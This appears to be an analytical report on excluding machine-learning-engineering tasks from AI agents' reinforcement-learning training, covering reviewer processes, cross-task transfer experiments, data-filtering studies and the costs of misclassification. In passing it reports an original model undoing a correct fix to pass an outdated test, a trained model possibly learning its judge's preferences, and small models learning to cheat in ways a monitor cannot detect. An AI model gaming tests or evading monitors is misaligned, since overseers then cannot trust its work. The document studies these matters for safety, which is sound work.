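A spot check can't replace the second stage. If a reviewer reads 300 random tasks and finds none that the rule covers, the covered share is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/300. But a set of 260,000 tasks could still contain nearly 2,600 that the rule covers.

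### Who decides doubtful cases, and on what record

One of Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 3 tasks is a doubtful case. The agent has to fix every fault in a monitoring service that compares incoming embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text or images) with an earlier batch and raises an alert if they have drifted. Snorkel AI calls the task machine learning monitoring, but the faults are in numerical routines, statistical tests, time windows, thresholds and the logic that suppresses repeated alerts.

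The agent trains no model, and a better embedding model wouldn't raise the score. The task also requires much of the same skill as another Snorkel AI task, in which the agent repairs a program that groups users' actions into sessions. A monitor for factory sensors could need the same statistics. Both rules should admit the task, but two competent reviewers could easily disagree about it, so the company needs someone to decide.

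The person who applies the rule shouldn't belong to the team that trains the agent, because that team benefits whenever a useful task gets in. A company could copy the review process that benchmark developers already use. Each Terminal-Bench proposal goes through reviewers, a language model judge and a senior reviewer. Desai and colleagues also run about three trial attempts and read the logs before a person gives final approval. Both processes check a task's quality, but the same people could answer the rule's questions while they have the files open. A senior reviewer from outside the training team would decide disputed cases, and an outside auditor could reread a sample of the admitted tasks.

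Most of the record exists already. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) shows the standard contents of a Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, metadata, the environment's files, a reference solution and tests. For a doubtful case, the company should add:

- the supplier's record of the task's origin and purpose, with the exact repository and commit, or the seed and generator;
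- each labeller's answers and reasons, and some scored attempts;
- the decision, who made it, and the earlier cases it relied on.

The last item matters most for consistency because a reviewer who encounters a broken fraud-score monitor next month can look up what happened to this one.

A decision should also expire when the task changes. Version 4 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks, and its numbering now shows whether old results need a new run, need only regrading, or can stand. Exclusion labels could use a similar scheme. When a grader changes, old benchmark results need only regrading, but the task needs a new exclusion label because the new grader can change the answer to the reward test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated graders. A company that trained on such a set would have to check the label of every task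 whose grader had changed, even though the instructions were the same.

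## Whether the excluded skill arises from permitted tasks

A company could label every environment correctly and still train an agent that is good at machine learning engineering, because the agent might learn the skill from permitted tasks. Several experiments from 2026 show that practice on one kind of agent task improves performance on others. None was designed to measure transfer to machine learning research, so their implications for an exclusion rule depend on what transferred.

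### From office work to software

Ritchie and colleagues provide the clearest case of transfer. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. After training, the model solved 26.3% of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro, up from 20.5%.

After training, the model also added less code, averaging 112 lines per problem compared with 416 before, and reread less of what it had already seen. One problem required making a parser preserve certain control characters. The original model did this correctly, but then undid the repair to pass an outdated test written for the old behaviour. The trained model kept the repair. The original model made a similar mistake in an office task. It noted that a first-year course wasn't allowed in a student's timetable, but added the course anyway while fixing an overloaded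 semester.

The training had two stages, which makes the result harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 had presumably been trained on programming, so the model may have learned some of its working habits along with the office skills.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same training run. An attempt that met fewer than half of the grader's criteria could still earn up to 0.4 for effort: 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to keep going and submit something. The model also improved on four other outside benchmarks. The smallest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2, at 2.8 points,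 or two or three tasks. Around ten of that benchmark's 89 tasks have some connection with machine learning, but there are no separate results for them.

The 5.8-point gain is about 2.6 times the standard error from the choice of test problems, so that choice is unlikely to explain the gain. But there was only one training run, and scores can differ by several points between runs of the same recipe. Two further passes over the 363 tasks made the model worse, which suggests that transfer depends on the variety of tasks as well as the amount of practice.

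### From short coding tasks to long projects

In their coding experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, once on each of 1,700 tasks, without an imitation stage. The model improved on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
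| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Terminal-Bench 4 mostly repeats version 3. If we count the two as one benchmark, the pooled gain is 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

SWE-Marathon is the most relevant benchmark here because 5 of its 20 tasks are machine learning engineering. Mehta and colleagues name only one of the newly solved tasks, a program that decompresses Zstandard files, which is unrelated to machine learning. They do not identify the other newly solved tasks, of which there are at least three.

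One task counted as failed for both models because it needed an A100 graphics processor that the team didn't have. In the task list published by Desai and colleagues, the task timed on an A100 is the one that moves a robot-control network to another library. So the model apparently had a chance at only four of the five machine learning tasks. The result is compatible with either no transfer to machine learning engineering or a good deal of it. Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 don't settle the matter either, because machine learning is one of their seven domains and Mehta and colleagues don't give scores by domain.

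Even a newly solved machine learning task would be weak evidence about the rule, because the 1,700 training tasks may include some machine learning. Mehta and colleagues say that the set has no tasks on compressors, hardware emulators or solvers for partial differential equations, but they don't say it has none on model training.

Individual attempts give a better idea of what transferred. Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one request with twenty requirements, the original model built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. In the Zstandard task, the trained model had no reference program to check against, so it first wrote a compressor and then tested whether its decompressor recovered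 the original files.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, rather than domain knowledge, most of which the original model already had. This is plausible because the graders' hidden tests rewarded the agent for checking every requirement, and a score of zero for breaking existing features rewarded caution, whatever the program was about. An exclusion rule that sorts tasks by their connection to machine learning would leave these incentives in place. However, the conclusion rests mainly on attempts the team chose to read from newly solved tasks.

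Surge AI, which sells training data, ran both the office and coding experiments using its own task collections. It benefits if customers believe its tasks improve agents at everything. The benchmarks came from outside the company, so the gains are probably real, but an independent team should repeat the work.

Careful checking would help with machine learning tasks. Desai and colleagues analysed 526 failures on SWE-Marathon and found signs of weak validation in 524. The missing configuration file that crashed Claude Opus 4.5's evaluation on PostTrainBench was a similar mistake to the two misplaced functions.

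### Larger training runs

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding environments. Xiaomi concludes that such training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". A chart shows improvement on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, but the text gives no figures for these gains and doesn't mention testing the model on machine learning research.

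Xiaomi's training method suggests that coding practice improves other skills only to a limited extent. Besides the coding environments, Xiaomi built 150,000 tasks for web search and 50,000 for general tool use. It trained specialist models for these and other areas, then had a single model learn from all of them. It probably would not have done this if coding practice had been enough.

Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at another. Yang and colleagues, who developed Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, found that training the model to follow precise instructions could make people like its answers less. Adding other subjects to the long-document training stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. The team chose the order of the training stages largely to limit such damage.

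The finished model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, and it beats the similar-sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a contest programming benchmark (87.2% to 74.6%). But it scores only 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 40.5% for the Qwen model. The two models differ in pretraining as well as in later training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The scores do show that a model can be excellent at programming and still be a fairly weak agent, which gives the separability premise some support.

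### Gains from practising research directly

Agents with plenty of general training still gain a lot from practising machine learning itself, so permitted tasks do not teach the whole skill. RSI-Prime raised the post-training score of GLM-5.3, already a capable agent, by almost 12 points. SandMLE, in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, produced smaller gains on Kaggle tasks.

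The most informative case is a model called Faraday, which Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained on 242 tasks from machine learning papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and a seventh of an H200 graphics processor to run a faithful version of the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw the figure. A language model judges five things:

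- how closely the figure matches the original;
- whether the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its computing budget;
- whether it worked honestly.

Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, but it can delegate the programming to GPT-5.5 and focus on what to try. On 68 unfamiliar tasks from papers that apply AI to science, it scored on average 8% higher than GPT-5.5 alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. It beat both on 60% of these tasks. It also outscored the model it was trained from, which had the same tools and access to GPT-5.5, so the difference must come from the training. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was better at scaling down an experiment while preserving its purpose, and less likely to take shortcuts that made its results look better.

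This suggests that GPT-5.5's training lacked something that 242 research tasks could supply. However, Faraday may have partly learned the judge's preferences, because the judge also ran on GPT-5.5 and provided the scores during training. Human experts did prefer Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher.

Faraday's result may also be a problem for the narrow rule, which admits many tasks based on scientific papers. If practice on machine learning papers improves work on scientific ones, practice on scientific papers may well improve work on machine learning. Nobody seems to have tested this.

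Direct practice can also make up for a large difference in model size. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters on automated research tasks, and these agents beat open models of 48 and 120 billion parameters on benchmarks kept out of training. The larger models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't show what the small models would have gained from an equal amount of general practice.

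Their method could also make review harder. Running every experiment takes too long, so for about 90% of the task groups a language model reads the agent's code and predicts the score it would get. Real results from the other 10% are used to correct the predictions. Such an environment can train an agent to do research without any model being built in the sandbox, so a program that looked only for graphics processors or training runs would miss it. The reward test would still exclude it if the predicted score is for a model the rule covers.

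### Three components of the skill

Machine learning engineering seems to combine three things, and an exclusion rule affects them differently. One SWE-Marathon task needs all three, giving the agent ten hours to raise a small Llama model's score on an instruction-following test from about 0.26 to at least 0.45. The agent trains the model through a remote service and writes the address of the result in a text file.

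- **Persistence and checking:** the agent has to recover from failed runs, watch the time and make sure that the address leads to the right model.
- **Knowledge from pretraining:** it has to know how fine-tuning works, what learning rates are sensible and which datasets exist.
- **Experimental judgement about models:** it has to decide whether a poor score comes from bad data or too little training, and whether a quick trial on a few examples says anything about a full run.

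An exclusion rule can't do much about persistence and checking, since office work and ordinary programming teach both. A rough calculation suggests how much they matter. Before training on RSI-Dojo, the larger Qwen agent completed a training run in 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench pairings and scored 13.08. Suppose that the other 13 pairings earned only the untrained models' average of 7.5. If the agent had completed all 28 runs with no improvement in their quality, its score would have been

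7.5 + (13.08 − 7.5) × 28/15 ≈ 17.9.

Its actual score after training was 29.95. On these assumptions, finishing more runs accounts for about 29% of the gain, and training on permitted tasks could probably have produced that part. The rest came from better runs, which could reflect more careful checking as well as better judgement.

The rule doesn't remove the knowledge a model gained in pretraining. Reinforcement learning may mainly help a model use what it already knows. Mehta and colleagues cite a study arguing that much of the improvement on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In that case, an agent that never practised machine learning would still have the knowledge but would use it less reliably.

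Of the skill's components, experimental judgement is the one the rule can affect most, though some of it is ordinary statistics. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes training agents to test hypotheses on simulated data, which both versions of the rule allow. Some of its instructions warn the agent about a feature of the data, such as clustering (observations that come in related groups), while others leave the agent to notice it.

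The same problem arises when an agent compares two ways of training a language model. Suppose it trains three models with each recipe and tests each model on 1,000 questions. The first recipe's models score 70, 72 and 74%, and the second's score 73, 75 and 77%. If the agent treats the 3,000 answers for each recipe as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points and looks significant. But answers from the same model are related, and if the agent compares the six models' scores instead, the standard error is 1.6 points. The difference is then only 1.8 standard errors, and with so few models it would need to be about 2.8 to be significant. An agent that has learned to treat patients from one hospital as a group may well avoid this mistake without having trained a model.

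The rule can withhold only more specific knowledge, such as how a language model responds to a change in its data, which small experiments predict large ones, and when a loss curve looks wrong. Textbooks cover some of this, and Kaggle tasks that the narrow rule permits probably teach some more.

### The objection that exclusion is futile

A critic could conclude that the rule isn't worth having. Permitted tasks teach persistence and checking, pretraining supplies the knowledge, and statistics and Kaggle tasks teach part of the judgement. A scaffold can provide some of what is missing, and stronger general models may supply the rest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, outscored both RSI-Dojo agents without their training.

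The rule can't keep an agent ignorant of machine learning engineering, as the critic says, but it only has to leave the agent noticeably worse at it. The gains from direct practice suggest that it could. The part of the skill it withholds may also matter more than its size suggests, because an agent that finishes every run but chooses its experiments badly, as agents often did when working on training data, will do a lot of competent work without making progress.

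General progress is the harder point to answer. The best published score on the original PostTrainBench rose by about 13 points between March and the end of November 2026, partly because OpenAI released a stronger model. If the rule lowered an agent's score by a dozen points, progress at this pace would make up the difference in less than a year. It could take longer if some of the newer models' improvement came from practice on the excluded tasks, but their developers haven't disclosed whether it did.

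The rule would probably delay AI research by agents rather than prevent it, so it is worthwhile only if the delay is long enough to be useful. Critics who call the rule futile would be right if an agent trained only on permitted tasks scored within a point or two of one that had also practised the excluded tasks.

### Why no published study tests the rule

No published study seems to have made that comparison. Each of the main experiments lacks something it would need.

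| Experiment | Training tasks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | 363 office tasks | Results on machine learning research |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 coding tasks | A check for machine learning in the training set, and results for each task |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | About 120,000 coding environments | Results on machine learning research |
| Falck and colleagues | 242 replications of machine learning papers | A copy with equal practice on permitted tasks |
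| Yang and colleagues | Automated research tasks | A copy with equal practice on permitted tasks |

Testing this properly would mean applying an effect test to the whole excluded category. The permitted training set would have to be large and varied, because results from training on a few hundred office tasks are weak evidence about an agent trained on thousands of environments of every kind.

The lack of such a study isn't surprising, because people who publish training experiments usually want to make agents better and have little reason to leave a skill out of training and measure how much performance drops. The companies with enough environments for a realistic test have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

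Surge AI could run a much smaller but still useful experiment by testing its office-trained model and the original model on PostTrainBench. By the earlier estimate, one pass with each would cost less than $4,000, though several passes would be better because the scores vary. The office tasks include no software engineering, so a clear gain would show that training on permitted tasks can improve an agent's post-training skills. The experiment wouldn't measure how much more the agent would have gained from practising post-training directly.

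## What wrong classifications cost in each direction

Nobody has measured how much worse an exclusion rule would make an agent, but staff who apply one still have to decide about every doubtful environment. If they exclude a permitted task, the agent misses useful practice, and if they admit an excluded one, it practises what the company wanted to withhold. How sure they should be before excluding a task depends on how bad each mistake is.

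### A threshold for doubtful environments

Let p be the probability that an environment belongs to the excluded class, C_over the cost of wrongly excluding an environment, and C_under the cost of wrongly admitting one. Excluding the environment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and admitting it has an expected cost of p × C_under. Excluding is therefore cheaper when p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over, which rearranges to

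p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If wrongly excluding a task has a loss of 1 and wrongly admitting one has a loss of 9, the threshold for exclusion is a probability of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 that the task belongs to the excluded class. At a probability of 20%, admitting the task has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and excluding it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the reviewer should exclude it even though it probably doesn't belong to the excluded class. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.45 for admitting and 0.95 for excluding, so the reviewer should admit it.

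The probability threshold for excluding a task depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A company that can't measure the harm from either mistake can ask how many permitted tasks it would give up to keep out one that the rule excludes. If the answer is one, it would exclude any task with more than a 50% chance of falling under the rule. The threshold drops to 10% if the answer is nine, and to 1% if it is 99. The company can estimate this chance from its own records. If senior reviewers excluded 30 of the last 100 disputed tasks of some kind, 30% is a reasonable starting point for the next one.

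### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 10,000 environments, of which 500 are machine learning engineering, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both machine learning engineering and permitted environments. The classifier correctly excludes 475 of the 500 and misses 25. It also wrongly excludes 5% of the 9,500 permitted environments, which is another 475, so half of the environments it excludes are permitted.

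When permitted tasks are much more common than machine learning tasks, even an accurate classifier can exclude more permitted tasks than machine learning ones. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. In a collection of 10,000 tasks where only 1.2% are machine learning, as in TerminalWorld, it would correctly flag 114 tasks and wrongly flag 494, so 81% of its exclusions would be mistakes.

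If wrongly excluding a permitted environment counts as 1 and missing one that should be excluded counts as 9, the classifier's mistakes total 475 + 25 × 9 = 700, compared with 500 × 9 = 4,500 for having no rule. A person could check the 950 flagged environments in about a month, at ten minutes each. If the reviewer is also right 95% of the time, and errs independently of the classifier, only 24 permitted environments stay excluded. But the reviewer also releases 24 that should have stayed excluded, which raises the number missed from 25 to 49. The total still falls, to 24 + 49 × 9 = 465.

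Using the threshold leads to the same decision. About 5% of the environments the reviewer clears are machine learning engineering, which is below the 10% threshold, so the company should admit them. If wrongly admitting an environment were 99 times as bad as wrongly excluding one, the threshold would be 1%, and the company should keep these environments out even though the reviewer cleared them.

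### Why the costs don't simply add up

These totals assume that 25 missed environments do 25 times as much harm as one. But an agent probably learns more from the first few tasks of a kind than from later ones. Suppose instead that its skill grows as

1 − e^(−n/100),

where n is the number of machine learning engineering environments in training and 1 is the most that such practice can add.

| Environments missed | Share of the 500 | Share of the full effect |
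|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 25 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 250 | 50% | 92% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% |

On this curve, a classifier that finds half the excluded environments prevents almost none of the effect. To keep the effect below 10%, the company has to find at least 98% of the 500, missing no more than ten. The number missed also matters more than the share. A company with 100,000 environments in the same proportions would miss 250 with the 95% classifier, and its agent would get 92% of the effect.

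The next table compares the two ways of counting. In the last column, the first missed environment still causes a loss of about 9, but later ones cause smaller losses as the curve flattens.

| Policy | Wrongly excluded | Missed | Cost if mistakes add up | Cost on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 500 | 4,500 | 894 |
| Classifier alone | 475 | 25 | 700 | 674 |
| Classifier, then a reviewer | 24 | 49 | 465 | 373 |

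The rule now looks much less valuable. The classifier alone saves 220 instead of 3,800, because its 25 misses remove much of the benefit and the 475 wrong exclusions do as much harm as before.

Because of the curve, past misses would also justify a looser threshold. After 250 misses, one more costs only about 0.7, so staff using the formula would admit any task with less than a 57% chance of belonging to the excluded class. A company should therefore choose its threshold by comparing whole policies, as in the table, and then keep to it.

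The 100 in the formula is also invented, and the result depends on it. With 1,000 instead, 25 missed environments would give about 6% of the effect of all 500, so the effect would be nearly proportional to the number missed. Published training runs suggest that a few hundred tasks are enough for a large gain. The RSI-Dojo agents, Faraday and the office-trained model of Ritchie and colleagues each learned from between 242 and 363 tasks or recorded attempts. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only nine machine learning tasks, and it performed about as well as agents based on much larger models, including GPT-5. For a weak agent, then, 25 missed environments could be enough for a large gain.

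Counting tasks leaves out how often the agent attempts each one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and attempts separately for this reason. If a company limits the attempts at each environment, it also limits what its agent can learn from environments that staff should have excluded but missed.

*Agent-World* (2026) gives some idea of the curve's shape. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains were large between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and smaller after that. These environments did not involve training models, so the results are better evidence for the curve's general shape than for its exact values.

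Training on more permitted environments also has diminishing returns. In *ToolVerse* (2026), the score on one tool-use benchmark rose from 27.57% with 200 environments to 32.12% with 300, but only to 32.37% with 422. Losing 475 of 9,500 permitted environments might therefore make little difference if the losses were random.

A classifier's mistakes usually cluster by field. If it reacts to machine learning vocabulary, it may wrongly exclude nearly every task on protein data, and the agent loses its first and most useful practice in that field. If it classifies RSI-Dojo's medical tasks as medicine instead of machine learning engineering, it will wrongly admit all of them. Staff should therefore count mistakes by field as well as in total.

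### Experiments with imperfect filters

The closest evidence on imperfect labels comes from experiments that remove a subject from pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters, and preferred removing too much to missing something. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two blocklist terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

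*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project's classifier found 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. That is slightly worse than in the invented example, yet filtering still worked. Wrong exclusions seem to do little harm when plenty of other text remains.

Missed text does more damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and they raised that error rate by flipping labels at random. Flipping a tenth of them, for instance, raises it to about 19%. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and later ones mattered less, much as on the invented curve.

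Rathi and Radford also tried lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text, up to half of the total. Even a poor classifier could then filter effectively, because larger models learned the permitted subjects from the remaining text. However, performance was lower in every area.

Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia, a narrow one that removed articles on biology and a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The broad filter left the model knowing less biology, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. When the team later retrained both models on biology, the broadly filtered one took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered model and the narrowly filtered one took 325, so the extra exclusions added little lasting protection.

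Developers can also handle imperfect labels by keeping the flagged text but letting it change only a small part of the model, which they delete after training. Once that part has specialised, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from text the classifier missed. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues on a bilingual model, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

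*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applied a similar method to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with half the labels missing. Ordinary filtering left the model as good at the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. With the new method, the model was only as good as an unfiltered one that had completed 60%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applied the idea to cheating in reinforcement learning. Filtering out flagged attempts there had left small models that cheated almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

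A company could try this with doubtful environments instead of excluding them. But nobody seems to have tested it on machine learning engineering, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would undo the separation in their models.

An exclusion rule should have a weaker effect than the pretraining filters in these experiments, because the filters remove the source of the knowledge and the rule leaves it in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Machine learning engineering has elements of both, so this finding could imply either a stronger or a weaker effect.

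A missed environment probably matters more than a missed document, because an agent may attempt it dozens of times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. But a company has thousands of environments instead of hundreds of millions of documents, so people can check a much larger share of them. The finding that the first few misses do the most damage is the most likely to carry over to environments. The numbers probably don't carry over, since most of these experiments measured how well small models predict text. Even *DETER*, published in November 2026, did not vary its classifier's quality.

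### What over-inclusion loses

The broad rule would do the most harm to science and data work. An agent with no practice at prediction could still build a model of hospital readmissions from what it has read, but it would be more likely to make mistakes that practice corrects. For example, it might not notice that a billing code leaks the answer because the hospital enters it only after a patient returns. Few hospitals could train their own agent to avoid such mistakes. If the handful of companies that make the best agents all followed the broad rule, nearly everyone who relies on those agents would be affected.

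Safety research is a harder case because researchers who want to make a model more honest, or find out whether it cheats, have to train and evaluate language models. An agent that never practises this work, for example on RSI-Dojo's safety tasks, will be less help with it. But exempting safety tasks would let agents learn the excluded skill, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes much the same steps as teaching it mathematics. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap this much. More accurate labels wouldn't help, because the same task belongs in both categories.

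A company could train a second version of the agent on the excluded environments and give only safety researchers access. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for filtered models, in which trusted users get a fully capable version. But the company would then have an agent with the skill it had decided to withhold, and its capabilities researchers would be tempted to use that agent.

The rule could also weaken a company's competitive position, though not all of that loss comes from over-inclusion. Slowing the company's own AI research is an intended effect of the rule. But if a bank buys a rival's agent because it predicts loan defaults better, the company has lost business with no benefit to safety. Losing business this way is also likely to make managers abandon the rule. And if customers move to a less careful company, the rule could speed up the development it was supposed to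 slow.

### What under-inclusion loses

Missed environments shorten any delay the rule achieves. If a rule lowered an agent's PostTrainBench score by a dozen points, it would set the agent back about eight months at this year's pace of progress. If 25 missed environments restored 22% of those points, the delay would shrink to about six months. That loss would matter, but at least two-thirds of the benefit would remain.

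False assurance could be worse. If a company says it trained its agent without machine learning engineering, officials may relax other precautions, such as waiting periods or monitoring of internal use. The statement covers the whole agent, so even a few dozen missed tasks could make it misleading.

Finding no mistakes in a spot check of 300 environments gives little protection here, because up to 1% of the admitted environments could still be mistakes. In the invented example, the classifier admitted 9,050 environments, so 1% is about 90, which would give 59% of the full effect on the curve. To be reasonably sure that at most ten got through, staff would have to read about 2,700 environments and find no mistakes, which would take one person nearly three months.

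Tests of the finished agent can also mislead. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on others, so the filter appeared to work. But further training on the missing proteins restored the ability for at most about $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues' models also did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

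An agent that scores badly on PostTrainBench might do much better with a good guide in its scaffold, or after a few hundred practice tasks. A company should test its agent with both kinds of help before telling anyone that the agent lacks the skill.

### Accepting mistakes in advance

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a reason to follow a rule even when it excludes something everyone agrees is harmless. A restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers from disturbance will turn away a quiet dog and admit a noisy child, so the ban is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The owner could instead tell the waiters to turn away whatever would disturb people, but they would then have to judge every case, and some would judge badly. In Schauer's account, a rule constrains people only if they follow it even where it serves its purpose poorly. Following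 it produces some wrong results but prevents worse mistakes by those who would otherwise decide.

Whether losing useful tasks is acceptable depends on who decides which ones to exempt. If the training team decides, outsiders can't easily check its reasons for calling a useful task harmless. This supports excluding all tasks that train language models, even well-intentioned ones. The argument is weaker for tabular prediction, where a mistaken exception would do less damage.

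In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares how much work rules and standards take. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case. A rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

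Suppose a precise rule for one kind of task takes 40 hours to write and ten minutes to apply to each task, while judging a task by its purpose takes two hours. The rule saves time once there are at least 22 such tasks. A large company will probably have that many deduplication tasks and that many kernel tasks. It may not have that many protein language model tasks, so reviewers might as well judge those individually.

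Kaplow also points out that a rule can be detailed. People often compare a simple rule with a sophisticated standard and then blame the simple rule's mistakes on its being a rule. "Exclude every task that fits a model" excludes too many tasks because it is simple. A longer rule with conditions for the grader, the data and the kind of model would make fewer mistakes and still settle most cases in advance.

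### Which mistake is worse

People who fear under-inclusion more can point to how Anthropic has handled biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Another argument is that over-inclusion is easier to reverse. A company can add a wrongly excluded environment to the next training run, but Rathi and Radford consider it extremely hard to remove an ability once a model has it.

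Neither argument fully applies here. One successful misuse in biology could be a disaster, whereas one missed training task hardly changes an agent. The danger comes from many missed tasks together, so it justifies checking the whole collection thoroughly more than being suspicious of each task. A company that discovers its mistake before release can also return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain, though this costs money. It can't undo the mistake this way once it has published the weights.

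The opposing view is that over-inclusion is certain to do harm now, while the benefit of exclusion is uncertain and may last less than a year. People who doubt the separability premise have the most reason to hold this view, because if agents learn most of the skill from permitted tasks, C_under is small and the threshold should be high. Overly broad restrictions are also hard to sustain. For example, within two months of launch, Anthropic had changed its classifier to reduce biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

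Companies are more likely to hear about tasks they wrongly excluded than tasks they wrongly admitted, because customers complain when an agent is bad at their work, but nobody complains that it is too good at machine learning. A company that responds only to complaints will therefore admit more and more tasks over time, even if its original threshold was right.

Under-inclusion seems the worse mistake for individual environments close to language model training. Missing a few dozen of them could lose much of the benefit of exclusion, while wrongly excluding a few dozen would hardly be noticeable. A threshold of 10% or lower makes sense for these environments. Over-inclusion is worse when it removes a whole field, such as predictive modelling in biology, because the agent then loses the practice that would have taught it most. A company should want much stronger evidence before excluding a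 field, preferably from an effect test.
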